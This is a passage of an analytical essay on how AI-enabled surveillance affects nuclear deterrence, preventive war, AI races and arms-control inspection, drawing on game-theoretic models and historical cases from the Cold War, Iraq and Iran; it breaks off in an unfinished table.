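A state would need extraordinary accuracy before a disarming nuclear strike made sense as a way to win something. Suppose state A is in a dispute with state B, which has 200 nuclear weapons that could each destroy one city, and A regards losing a city as ten times worse than losing the whole dispute. Even if A could destroy each weapon with 99.9 percent probability, it would expect to lose 0.2 cities, which is twice as bad as losing the dispute. A chapter from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, reports that optimists about deterrence often argue along these lines and think even a vulnerable arsenal has a large deterrent effect.

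The calculation changes if A fears that B is about to attack. Suppose A thinks there is a probability q that B will soon launch all 200 weapons. A then expects 200q explosions on its territory if it waits, and two if it strikes first and leaves two of B's weapons intact. By this count, striking first is better once q exceeds 1 percent. If the strike would leave 20 weapons, q would have to exceed 10 percent. Better tracking therefore lowers the probability of attack at which A would strike out of fear, even if A would never attack for gain.

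This count assumes that 200 explosions are ten times as bad as 20, and nuclear strategists disagree about that. According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold that 20 would already be unbearable, so a strike that leaves 20 surviving weapons gains A almost nothing. US policy has long favoured what strategists call damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Better technology cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what leaders would consider tolerable. An AI tracking system that finds 90 percent of an arsenal changes little on the academic view, but on the damage-limitation view it could change a leader's decision in a crisis.

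### Evidence that nuclear weapons are easier to find and destroy

In a 2017 Belfer Center brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear arsenals are becoming less safe from attack. States have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press say that accurate missiles now undermine hardening, better sensors undermine hiding, and cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to find.

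Their clearest evidence is the improvement in missile accuracy. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If one warhead were fired at each of 200 silos, the expected number destroyed would rise from about 18 to about 180. With two warheads per silo and independent errors, the modern missiles would destroy about 198. B could still save its silo missiles by launching them before the warheads arrived.

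Lieber and Press conclude that further nuclear arms cuts could be dangerous, because they reduce the number of targets while the non-nuclear means of attacking them improve. The effect of arsenal size on A's chances supports this, at least for small arsenals. Lieber and Press expect the strongest states to keep their forces safe and states with small arsenals to struggle to do so.

Lieber and Press's evidence on hiding is less conclusive. They acknowledge that mobile weapons are still very hard to find, and that the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for extending their argument to American missile submarines.

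More support comes from Cold War records. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how the United States followed Soviet missile submarines that many analysts believed were untraceable. Early Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of the United States. At a certain depth, sound travels through the ocean for hundreds of miles with little loss, and American hydrophones on the seabed used the submarines' noise to find their rough position. Quieter American submarines then followed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. They followed so closely that they collided with Soviet submarines at least three times in 1970 alone.

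In the 1970s the Soviet Union built submarines with longer-range missiles that could stay near home, where its navy could protect them and the hydrophones worked less well. The United States responded with new sonar ships and, reportedly, taps on Soviet undersea cables. An admiral who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s later said he had felt confident he could seriously harm the Soviet missile submarines at short notice, though he never had to test this.

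Mobile missiles were harder to find. A secret American programme from 1985 aimed to be able to destroy 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet force. If the force had 200 weapons, 50 to 100 would survive. Long and Green think the United States had some success finding the launchers by listening to their radios and those of accompanying vehicles, and by mapping their usual routes over many years. Much of the evidence is still classified, and Long and Green take no position on whether a disarming strike would have worked at any particular time.

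They also argue that the Scud hunt is a poor guide to how hard mobile nuclear missiles would be to find. American aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against the launchers without a confirmed kill, but nobody had mapped the launch sites beforehand, and the launcher crews got their orders by courier and landline. A nuclear force that avoided radio would be hard to command, and its government might have to let junior officers decide when to fire.

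### What AI adds to the search

AI seems well suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably has many pictures of them, including the launchers that China parades through Beijing. A model trained on these pictures could rule out most of a launcher's possible locations. Winter-Levy thinks this could reduce the area an attacker has to search or bombard by orders of magnitude.

Even with faster analysis, a system needs enough data to track a moving truck, and Fetter and Sankaran (2024) explain in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* why that data is hard to get. Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, and over land they have both for about 30 percent of the year. In 2021, cameras could have observed two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, all four at once, for less than 1 percent of the year. Continuous tracking therefore needs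 radar. In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 radar satellites would cost $66 billion to $95 billion over 20 years and could image a given area only 20 to 40 percent of the time.

Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each, but each surveys only about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs would have. Matching the coverage of one large satellite would therefore take about a hundred of them and cost $500 million to $1 billion, compared with roughly $1 billion for each additional large satellite in the earlier estimate. On these figures the saving per area covered is modest, although many small satellites would pass overhead more often and be harder to shoot down.

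AI might change this by making the satellites cheaper. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the requirements for a disarming strike have been physically possible to meet but too expensive. He suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90%, since much of that cost is for engineering, testing and paperwork. A state with a large lead in AI could then build satellites, underwater drones and interceptors faster than its rival could respond.

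To find submarines, a machine could combine sonar with radar images of the sea surface and readings of the small magnetic disturbance that a steel hull causes. Pimpale suggests that radar could detect a moving submarine's wake, that laser sensors on satellites could find a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and that underwater drones could then follow it.

Submarines seem hard to detect by their wakes. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if the operator already knew where to look, but a submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable waves. Drones are a more plausible threat to submarines, but most cannot operate for long, and Winter-Levy doubts that a state could deploy enough of them to expose the submarines in even part of the ocean.

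A state whose forces are being hunted would also respond. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes mobile missiles and the hunt for them as two systems that adapt to each other. A state can cover roads with netting, build decoys, play submarine recordings underwater or disable satellites in a crisis. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would fit inside what looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Analysts using satellite pictures could not have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries.

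MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023) argues that many studies underestimate mobile missiles because they assume crews will operate them badly. His model shows that simple changes in how crews operate can keep the missiles safe today. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* is more cautious about China's missiles. Li finds that simple countermeasures would seriously hamper tracking by radar satellites, but that the American arsenal is so large that the missiles' survival is still not guaranteed. Li concludes that neither China nor the United States can be completely confident of an advantage.

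A lasting ability to disarm a large nuclear power therefore looks unlikely while that power keeps adapting, though a temporary one is easier to imagine. Winter-Levy describes a race between how fast AI improves and how fast threatened states adjust, with dangerous periods whenever AI gets ahead. These periods could also create a commitment problem, because the stronger state would lose its advantage if it waited.

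### Why a state may hide its ability to find weapons

A state that can secretly track its rival's weapons might win concessions by revealing this ability, but the rival could then counter it. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could duplicate the capability, and if the rival may not be able to counter it. Otherwise the state tends to keep the secret, so its rival bargains without knowing the real balance of power.

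By this reasoning, states will usually hide AI tracking of mobile missiles. A rival that learned which signals revealed its launchers could quickly change them, or use cheap nets and decoys. The tracking would also be easy to hide. Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not see a breakthrough in analysing data a state already collects, whereas they would notice sensors spreading across the ocean floor.

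Secret tracking would make a disarming strike easier without helping the two states reach a deal. If B doesn't know that A can find most of its weapons, it may refuse concessions and bring on a war, much as the bluffing state does in Chadefaux's model. Rumours of such a system could also cause trouble, since B can't check them and may assume they are true.

### False confidence in the stronger state

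A government considering a disarming strike would depend on an estimate of its chance of success that it could not properly test. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program trained on oblique views of a single missile. When tested on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 percent of the time but reported a 90 percent success rate. If the government made the same error about its chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it would expect about 20 to survive, but about 150 would.

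A rival can cause such errors deliberately. Changes to an image that are too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. The rival can find such changes without a copy of A's system. It can train its own network to do the same job and look for changes that fool it, then use them against A, because images that fool one network often fool others. Altering a physical object, such as a truck seen from space, to get the same effect is harder, but researchers have done it with road signs.

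Testing would not remove the doubt. To be 95 percent confident that its system fails less than 1 percent of the time, A would need about 300 realistic trials in a row without a failure. It would need more than 10,000 to be as confident of the 0.03 percent failure rate that would give it a 95 percent chance of destroying every target. A can check its tracking in peacetime against launchers on routine patrol, but B may save its best decoys and hiding methods for a war. A also could not rehearse a simultaneous attack on all of B's submarines without risking war.

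Lalwani doubts that a president would simply believe a report that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. That scepticism would help prevent a war, but it may be weakest under time pressure and stress, when it is most needed. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that people tend to trust machines too much, particularly in those conditions. Shanahan also worries that leaders may not know that AI has shaped what they are reading, because ordinary intelligence systems feed into nuclear decisions.

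Calabria argues in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit* (2026) that better AI may not solve this problem. A more capable system would make fewer routine errors, so leaders would have less practice at catching them, and it might be more persuasive when it was wrong. It could encourage a leader to overestimate an enemy's vulnerability to a first strike. A government could require its AI to report how often similar estimates had been wrong, but the government has no record of past disarming strikes to compare with.

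### How the weaker state may react

Fear of a disarming strike can cause a war even if nobody could carry one out, just as the imagined missile gap led some Americans to argue for attacking first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly argues that the risks countries take with AI in nuclear forces depend on their beliefs about technological progress as well as on the progress itself.

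B's simplest response is to build more weapons. If each weapon has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed in a first strike, going from 200 weapons to 400 raises the average number of survivors from two to four. Building them is slow and expensive, and the rival may respond by expanding its own forces, but it does not make B more likely to fire by mistake.

B could also send its launchers out of their bases and its submarines to sea. In the long run this makes them safer, but dispersing them during a crisis can be dangerous. Suppose A could destroy 99 percent of B's launchers in their garages but only half of them after they had dispersed. If A attacks at once, B keeps two weapons. If A waits a few hours, B keeps 100. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a state that can see these preparations may think it has a brief opportunity to attack, even if it cannot track the launchers once they disperse.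 Constant patrols in peacetime would avoid the sudden change, but they wear out equipment and increase the risk of accidents.

Under a policy of launch on warning, B fires when its sensors report incoming missiles. This protects weapons that A has already found, because they leave before A's warheads arrive, but a false alarm could start a war. If B's system had a 1 percent chance each year of producing a false alarm convincing enough to trigger a launch, the chance of at least one in 30 years would be about 26 percent. B might also authorize junior commanders to fire, in case an attack cut off its leaders. This would make retaliation more certain, but more people could then start a nuclear war by mistake.

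Striking first is B's least plausible response, since A would still have most of its arsenal and could destroy B in return. A first strike would make sense to B's leaders only if they were nearly sure that A was about to attack and that their own weapons would not survive. But A knows that B might reason this way, which gives A another reason to fear an attack and act early.

Attacks on nuclear forces can also happen without nuclear war. Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* describes how Ukraine hid drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases in June 2025 and launched them by remote control over Russia's mobile phone network. By Ukraine's count, the drones destroyed at least ten nuclear-capable bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. The attack needed no advanced tracking, because the bombers were parked at air bases. Russia still had its missiles and submarines, but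 a state with a much smaller arsenal might have seen such an attack as the start of an attempt to disarm it.

### When surveillance steadies relations

Surveillance can also reduce the fear of attack. In 1978, President Carter called reconnaissance satellites "an important stabilizing factor in world affairs" because they helped to monitor arms control agreements (Wilson 2021, *More to See and More to Hide*). A state that can count its rival's missiles has less reason to assume the worst and build more of its own. It can also be surer that its rival is not preparing an attack, which is consistent with Early and Gartzke's finding that states with satellites have fewer serious disputes.

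Wilson thinks the United States and Russia have little reason to fear satellites exposing their forces, because their arsenals are so large, but that China and other nuclear states could see this exposure as a threat.

AI could also help prevent mistaken launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other systems could compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so these systems could make launch on warning less dangerous. They are among the safer military uses of AI because they need no information about where the rival's weapons are hidden. But if a system wrongly classified a real attack as a false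 alarm, a state that relied on launch on warning would be unable to respond, so its government might be reluctant to trust the system.

Large groups of small satellites could also reduce the pressure to strike first. A state that relies on a few big satellites for warning and communication may fear that an enemy will blind it with a handful of shots. Hundreds of small ones are much harder to destroy, so the state would have less reason to fire before it lost contact with its forces.

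A conventional invasion takes weeks to prepare, so daily pictures are enough to reveal it without showing where any nuclear launcher will be an hour later. Preparations for a nuclear attack are quicker and harder to interpret. A state that sends its submarines to sea may be about to attack or may fear that its rival will, and the pictures look the same in both cases.

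## Could exposing a weapons or AI programme provoke an attack?

A state may fear weapons that its rival is still developing more than those the rival already has, because it can still stop the unfinished ones by attacking first. Political scientists call such an attack a preventive war. Accurate information seems most likely to do harm in this situation, because a government that discovers a secret programme may be willing to go to war over it.

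*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make, whereas in a standard commitment problem one state will grow stronger whatever anyone does. If rivals can see the choice perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and peace holds. If they can't, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only when it is too late to stop. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

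### Attacking on suspicion

Suppose A holds 0.7 of a prize worth 1 and B holds 0.3. B can spend 0.1 on a weapons programme that would raise its share to 0.5. If A attacks before B finishes, A ends up with 0.65 and B with 0.1, less anything B spent on the programme. A would rather attack than let B finish, which would leave A with 0.5, but it prefers peace if B stays unarmed.

If A can see everything, B stays unarmed, because arming would bring an attack and leave B with nothing. If A can see nothing, B arms a quarter of the time and A attacks half the time. At those rates, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. Three quarters of A's attacks then hit B when it has no programme.

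Now give A sensors that detect some real programmes and never raise a false alarm.

| Chance of detecting a programme | How often B arms | Attacks on an unarmed B | Attacks on a real programme | Total risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 27.0% | 27.4% | 11.8% | 39.2% |
| 20% | 29.4% | 11.8% | 9.8% | 21.6% |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even sensors that detect only a quarter of programmes can prevent war here. B gets 0.4 if its programme goes undetected and nothing if it is detected, so at that detection rate arming gives B 0.3 on average, no more than it gets by not arming. If the sensors detect less than a quarter of programmes, they make B slightly more likely to arm, because A is reassured when they detect nothing.

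A's ignorance is more dangerous for an innocent B when A would lose less by attacking. If A could end up with 0.68 by attacking, a 10 percent suspicion that B was armed would be enough to justify it, and without sensors nine in ten attacks would hit an unarmed B.

### When a clear sighting leads to war

The deterrent works only if B knows about the sensors and is willing to give up the weapons. Some governments may think they cannot survive without such weapons, or may have started developing them before the sensors improved.

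Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B has a programme it will not abandon. In the original example, A attacks only when its suspicion exceeds 25 percent, so without sensors there is no war. Sensors that detect 90 percent of programmes raise the risk of war to 9 percent. But if A's initial suspicion is 40 percent, it is certain to attack without sensors. With them, it attacks only when it detects a programme, and the risk falls to 36 percent. So when B cannot be deterred, better monitoring makes war less likely only if A was already suspicious enough to attack, and otherwise makes it more likely.

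Monitoring also loses much of its benefit if B doesn't know about it. If A secretly acquired the 90 percent sensors in the first example, B would still arm a quarter of the time and A would attack about 22 percent of the time. That is better than 50 percent, but announcing the sensors would have reduced the risk to zero.

Even after A clearly sees B's programme, both sides would do better if B scrapped it than if A attacked. A would have 0.7 instead of 0.65, and B would have 0.2 instead of nothing. An attack makes sense only if B refuses, or if A can't be sure that B has scrapped everything and won't start again. A also needs time to negotiate. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a rival finishes its weapons predicts preventive war better than the existence of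 a programme. An early sighting is therefore much less dangerous than a late one. If an attack would leave A worse off than living with an armed B, as it might against a nuclear power, a sighting changes what A will concede but gives it no reason to attack.

Uncertainty about future power may also keep some states from fighting. Models of commitment problems usually assume that states know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead models states that estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than earlier models predict. AI that confidently forecast a rival's growth could remove some of this restraint, even if the forecast were correct.

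### Iraq and Iran

Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American-led invasion of Iraq in March 2003. UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 and returned only in November 2002. Shortly before they returned, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. They also concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to remain unsure about his weapons, but the same doubt hurt him with the United States.

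The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that a state can attack over weapons that do not exist. It is weaker evidence that better information would have prevented the war. On 7 March, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began about two weeks later.

How much a government is reassured when inspectors find nothing depends on how likely it thinks they were to find a real programme. Suppose it starts with a 40 percent suspicion that a programme exists. If it thinks inspectors would find a real programme nine times in ten, its suspicion falls to about 6 percent. If it thinks they would find one only one time in five, its suspicion falls only to about 35 percent. A better search by AI would likewise have done little to reassure Washington if Washington had not trusted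 it. The Bush administration also wanted to remove Saddam, and Lindsey argues that it chose not to learn more.

Outsiders knew a great deal about Iran's nuclear programme before it was attacked in 2025. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iran's enrichment plants and reported how much uranium it had. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. With further enrichment, that was enough for about ten bombs. American intelligence agencies had judged that spring that Iran was not building a bomb. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later.

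Close inspection did not protect Iran, but this doesn't contradict Debs and Monteiro, whose prediction of peace assumes that rivals can see the decision to arm. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium but could not tell whether its leaders would decide to turn it into a weapon. Precise figures for the stockpile may have made that uncertainty more frightening. Inspectors had also lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, after Iran cut their access in 2021.

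The attack on Iran does not show that inspection was harmful. Israel had its own intelligence, and it had damaged Iran's air defences in 2024, which made an attack less risky. Without inspectors, Israel or the United States might have attacked years earlier, based on a less accurate estimate of Iran's programme.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in late February 2026, after inspectors had been unable for months to verify what had happened to the enriched uranium. The second war began with much less information than the first, which better fits the account in which states attack on suspicion. But the governments had many other disputes, and the first war had already shown that an attack was feasible, so neither war isolates the effect of information.

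### Knowing who is ahead in a race

An AI programme could raise similar fears if it seemed likely to give its owner a large military advantage. Most formal work on information in AI races, however, focuses instead on the danger that competitors will neglect safety and cause a disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have some ability and choose a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 it is worth half as much as the team's own success.

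The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. The range of ability is the gap between the weakest and strongest possible team. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for this entire gap when the range is 1, but only half of it when the range is 2.

| Enmity | Range of ability | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
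|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19% | 23% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut safety, because it will probably lose otherwise, so knowing only one's own ability is worse than knowing nothing. When everyone's ability is public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader must cut its safety to 0.3. The other team could then catch up only by abandoning safety completely, which would make disaster certain, and that is no better for the team than losing. With a lead of 0.8, the leader could keep its safety at 0.8.

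Armstrong and colleagues conclude that ignorance is safest, but ignorance is also the hardest condition to preserve. They argued in 2013 that research teams were effectively ignorant of their own ability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Teams are much less ignorant now that developers can compare their systems on the same tests.

Their model also leaves out luck, because the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a number they call decisiveness, which determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1, 77 percent if it is 6 and 98 percent if it is 20. States are tempted to cut safety only when a small lead matters, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

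Decisiveness also determines whether states should see each other's progress. When progress is public, states compete less if one is far ahead and more if they are close. In one illustration with high enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. If AI systems do much of the research on their successors, a small lead could grow quickly, and the race would probably be decisive.

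Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the close race with Sputnik. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority before the Soviet launch in 1957. The launch showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, so he sped the programme up, and the first American satellite followed four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. But secrecy can also push a rival to build weapons. Fear of German progress drove the American atomic bomb project, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they do not test it.

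Knowing whether a rival has stopped racing may matter more than knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competition between AI firms. If the risk of disaster is high enough relative to profits, each firm in the model prefers to stop if and only if its rivals do. When firms cannot reliably see who has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition in which each holds out, hoping the others will quit first. Monitoring would help such firms because they already want to stop together.

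None of these models includes war, so a state that falls behind can give up or cut back on safety, but it can't attack the leader. This omission matters most when the gap is large. In the models, a state that sees it is far behind competes less, which makes a disaster less likely. A real state with the same knowledge could instead launch a preventive war while it still can.

### Would shared knowledge of AI make war less likely?

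Delaney thinks shared knowledge of the most advanced AI systems probably reduces the chance of war, other things being equal. But Delaney warns that a country that learned more about its rival's progress might become more worried and more likely to fight, and calls for further research. On this view, the country would fear what its rival could do after developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Delaney thinks there is a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. Other countries could then do little to hold it to its earlier promises.

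Accurate knowledge of a rival's weapons or AI programme could have opposite effects at different times in the same race. While the two countries are roughly level, it could correct an exaggerated fear of falling behind. Once one country is about to take a clear lead, the same knowledge could confirm the other's fear.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. The United States and China lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues still think an attack would become more likely if a rival's systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. Some of the present restraint therefore depends on the danger being hard to see,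 and better monitoring would weaken that restraint.

### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of attack to keep the peace. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. If every state expected this, none would make the attempt. The logic is the same as in Debs and Monteiro's transparent case, and it also depends on transparency.

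The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing ahead only if holding back makes sabotage less likely. Suppose sabotage does 60 units of damage but cannot stop a project, and racing ahead gains the state 30 units. Racing is then worthwhile unless it raises the chance of sabotage by at least 50 percentage points. If a rival would sabotage 90 percent of dangerous projects and 50 percent of harmless ones, racing raises the chance by only 40 points and the threat fails. If the rival would sabotage 70 percent of dangerous projects and 10 percent of harmless ones, racing raises the chance by 60 points and the threat works, although more of the dangerous projects escape sabotage. An intelligence service that treats every large data centre as a threat would weaken deterrence.

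AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what was really a national cloud computing service. The opposite error is to miss a rival's better algorithm because it needs few chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised senior American officials partly because it had needed much less computing infrastructure than leading American models.

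The essay raises further difficulties. A breakthrough may draw on work at many laboratories, and it may come too quickly for spies to report it in time. Spying on a project to judge its progress also looks much like spying to copy it. And a state that fears sabotage has reason to make its AI look less capable than it is.

Rivals also have to agree on what would justify sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay from a research institute focused on AI risk, argues that the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a project. A commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute doubts that a great power would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. A threshold based on something visible, such as data-centre size, would be easier to check but would miss gains from better algorithms.

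Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, states will consider sabotage, and poor surveillance would be dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts the proposal. This is a good argument for improving surveillance, but it doesn't show that surveillance will become good enough for the threat of sabotage to work as a deterrent.

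AI could also make the milder forms of sabotage less effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better AI-enabled monitoring could help a state protect its own projects from covert interference. If those projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. A rival government would then have to estimate what the computers in a nuclear power's data centres were doing, and use that estimate to decide whether to bomb them.

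## Can states prove their strength without exposing their forces?

A government that fears a rival will misjudge its strength and attack could let the rival inspect its forces. The Confederates let Wilder count their guns at Munfordville, at little risk because his small garrison could hardly have used what he saw. Opening a missile base to inspectors is much riskier, because they may learn how to destroy it.

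Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, study this problem in agreements to limit weapons. They ask, much as Fearon does, why two rivals so rarely agree to the balance of power that an arms race would produce and save the money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state can let inspectors go wherever they like. If the inspectors were certain to catch cheating, neither side would lose by trying a deal, because if it broke down, both would be where they would have been without one. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections had no military side effects, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

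### Enough transparency, but not too much

Suppose B promises A not to build a new weapon. By building it secretly, B would gain 0.3 if A didn't notice and lose 0.2 if A did. The deal is worth 0.6 to A. Attacking B would be worth 0.5 to A, plus any advantage from what A's inspectors had seen.

| Chance that inspectors catch B arming | B's average gain from arming | A's value for attacking if the sites hold few other secrets | A's value for attacking if they hold many |
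|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.575 | 0.65 |
| 80% | -0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 100% | -0.20 | 0.625 | 0.75 |

B keeps its promise if the inspectors have at least a 60 percent chance of catching a violation. A keeps the peace if attacking is worth no more than 0.6. When the sites hold few other secrets, any detection rate between 60 and 80 percent satisfies both conditions. When they hold many, A prefers to attack once the rate passes 40 percent, so no rate satisfies both. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. It creates a commitment problem because A can't promise to ignore what its inspectors learn.

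Better satellites can make a deal possible because they leave less for inspectors to do. If satellites alone caught B 30 percent of the time, inspectors would have to add only 30 percentage points. Even at sites with many secrets, this would raise A's value for attacking only to 0.575. AI that helps inspectors learn more from each visit is less certain to help. If it doubled both the chance of catching B and the military value of what the inspectors saw, the two sides would need half as many visits, but those visits would reveal just as much of military value in total. At sites with many secrets, a deal becomes possible only if inspectors can achieve the same chance of detection while revealing a third less.

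In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, a state in their model would refuse inspectors even if everyone knew it was arming, because openness would weaken it in a war. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a state has something illegal to hide.

### Three arms races

After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had to check that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

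Senior American officials thought the obstruction meant that Iraq still had weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, think it reflected Saddam's fear of being overthrown. They reject the view that he kept others unsure about his weapons to deter Iran, because Koblentz found ample evidence against it. They also conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. This conclusion is less convincing because Washington wanted to remove Saddam.

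Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check the limits. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, so a limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. If France had seen what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman consider another explanation, that states were trying to limit offensive weapons, and find little support for it in the records.

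Britain was hiding its weakness, which is what rivals need to know under the bargaining model. A method that proved strength while hiding weak points would not have appealed to Britain. But if such a method were safe and cheap, strong states would use it, and a state that declined would look weak.

The best historical example of states proving something about their forces with little exposure comes from the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Both superpowers saw early in the Cold War that inspectors could also spy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify such a ban, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. For the treaty, American officials devised a sensor to stand outside a missile factory. It could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the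 technical details of the permitted ones. Inspectors could catch enough violations this way, though not all of them.

The theory would be doubtful if rivals often admitted inspectors to sites full of other secrets, or often failed to agree on limits that satellites alone could check. It is hard to test because the main evidence of how dangerous inspections were comes from officials' statements, and officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can always cite spying. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their own military had opposed inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented.

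### Which technologies are hardest to limit

In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, but in 1972 they agreed to limit their missiles without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the 1972 agreement. The missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s, Soviet nuclear missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets stood on large, well-known launch pads.

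Inspectors have to see more when military and civilian versions of a technology look alike. They also learn more that is unrelated to the treaty when armies and industries use the technology for many purposes. The table shows how agreements have turned out for each combination of these two conditions.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
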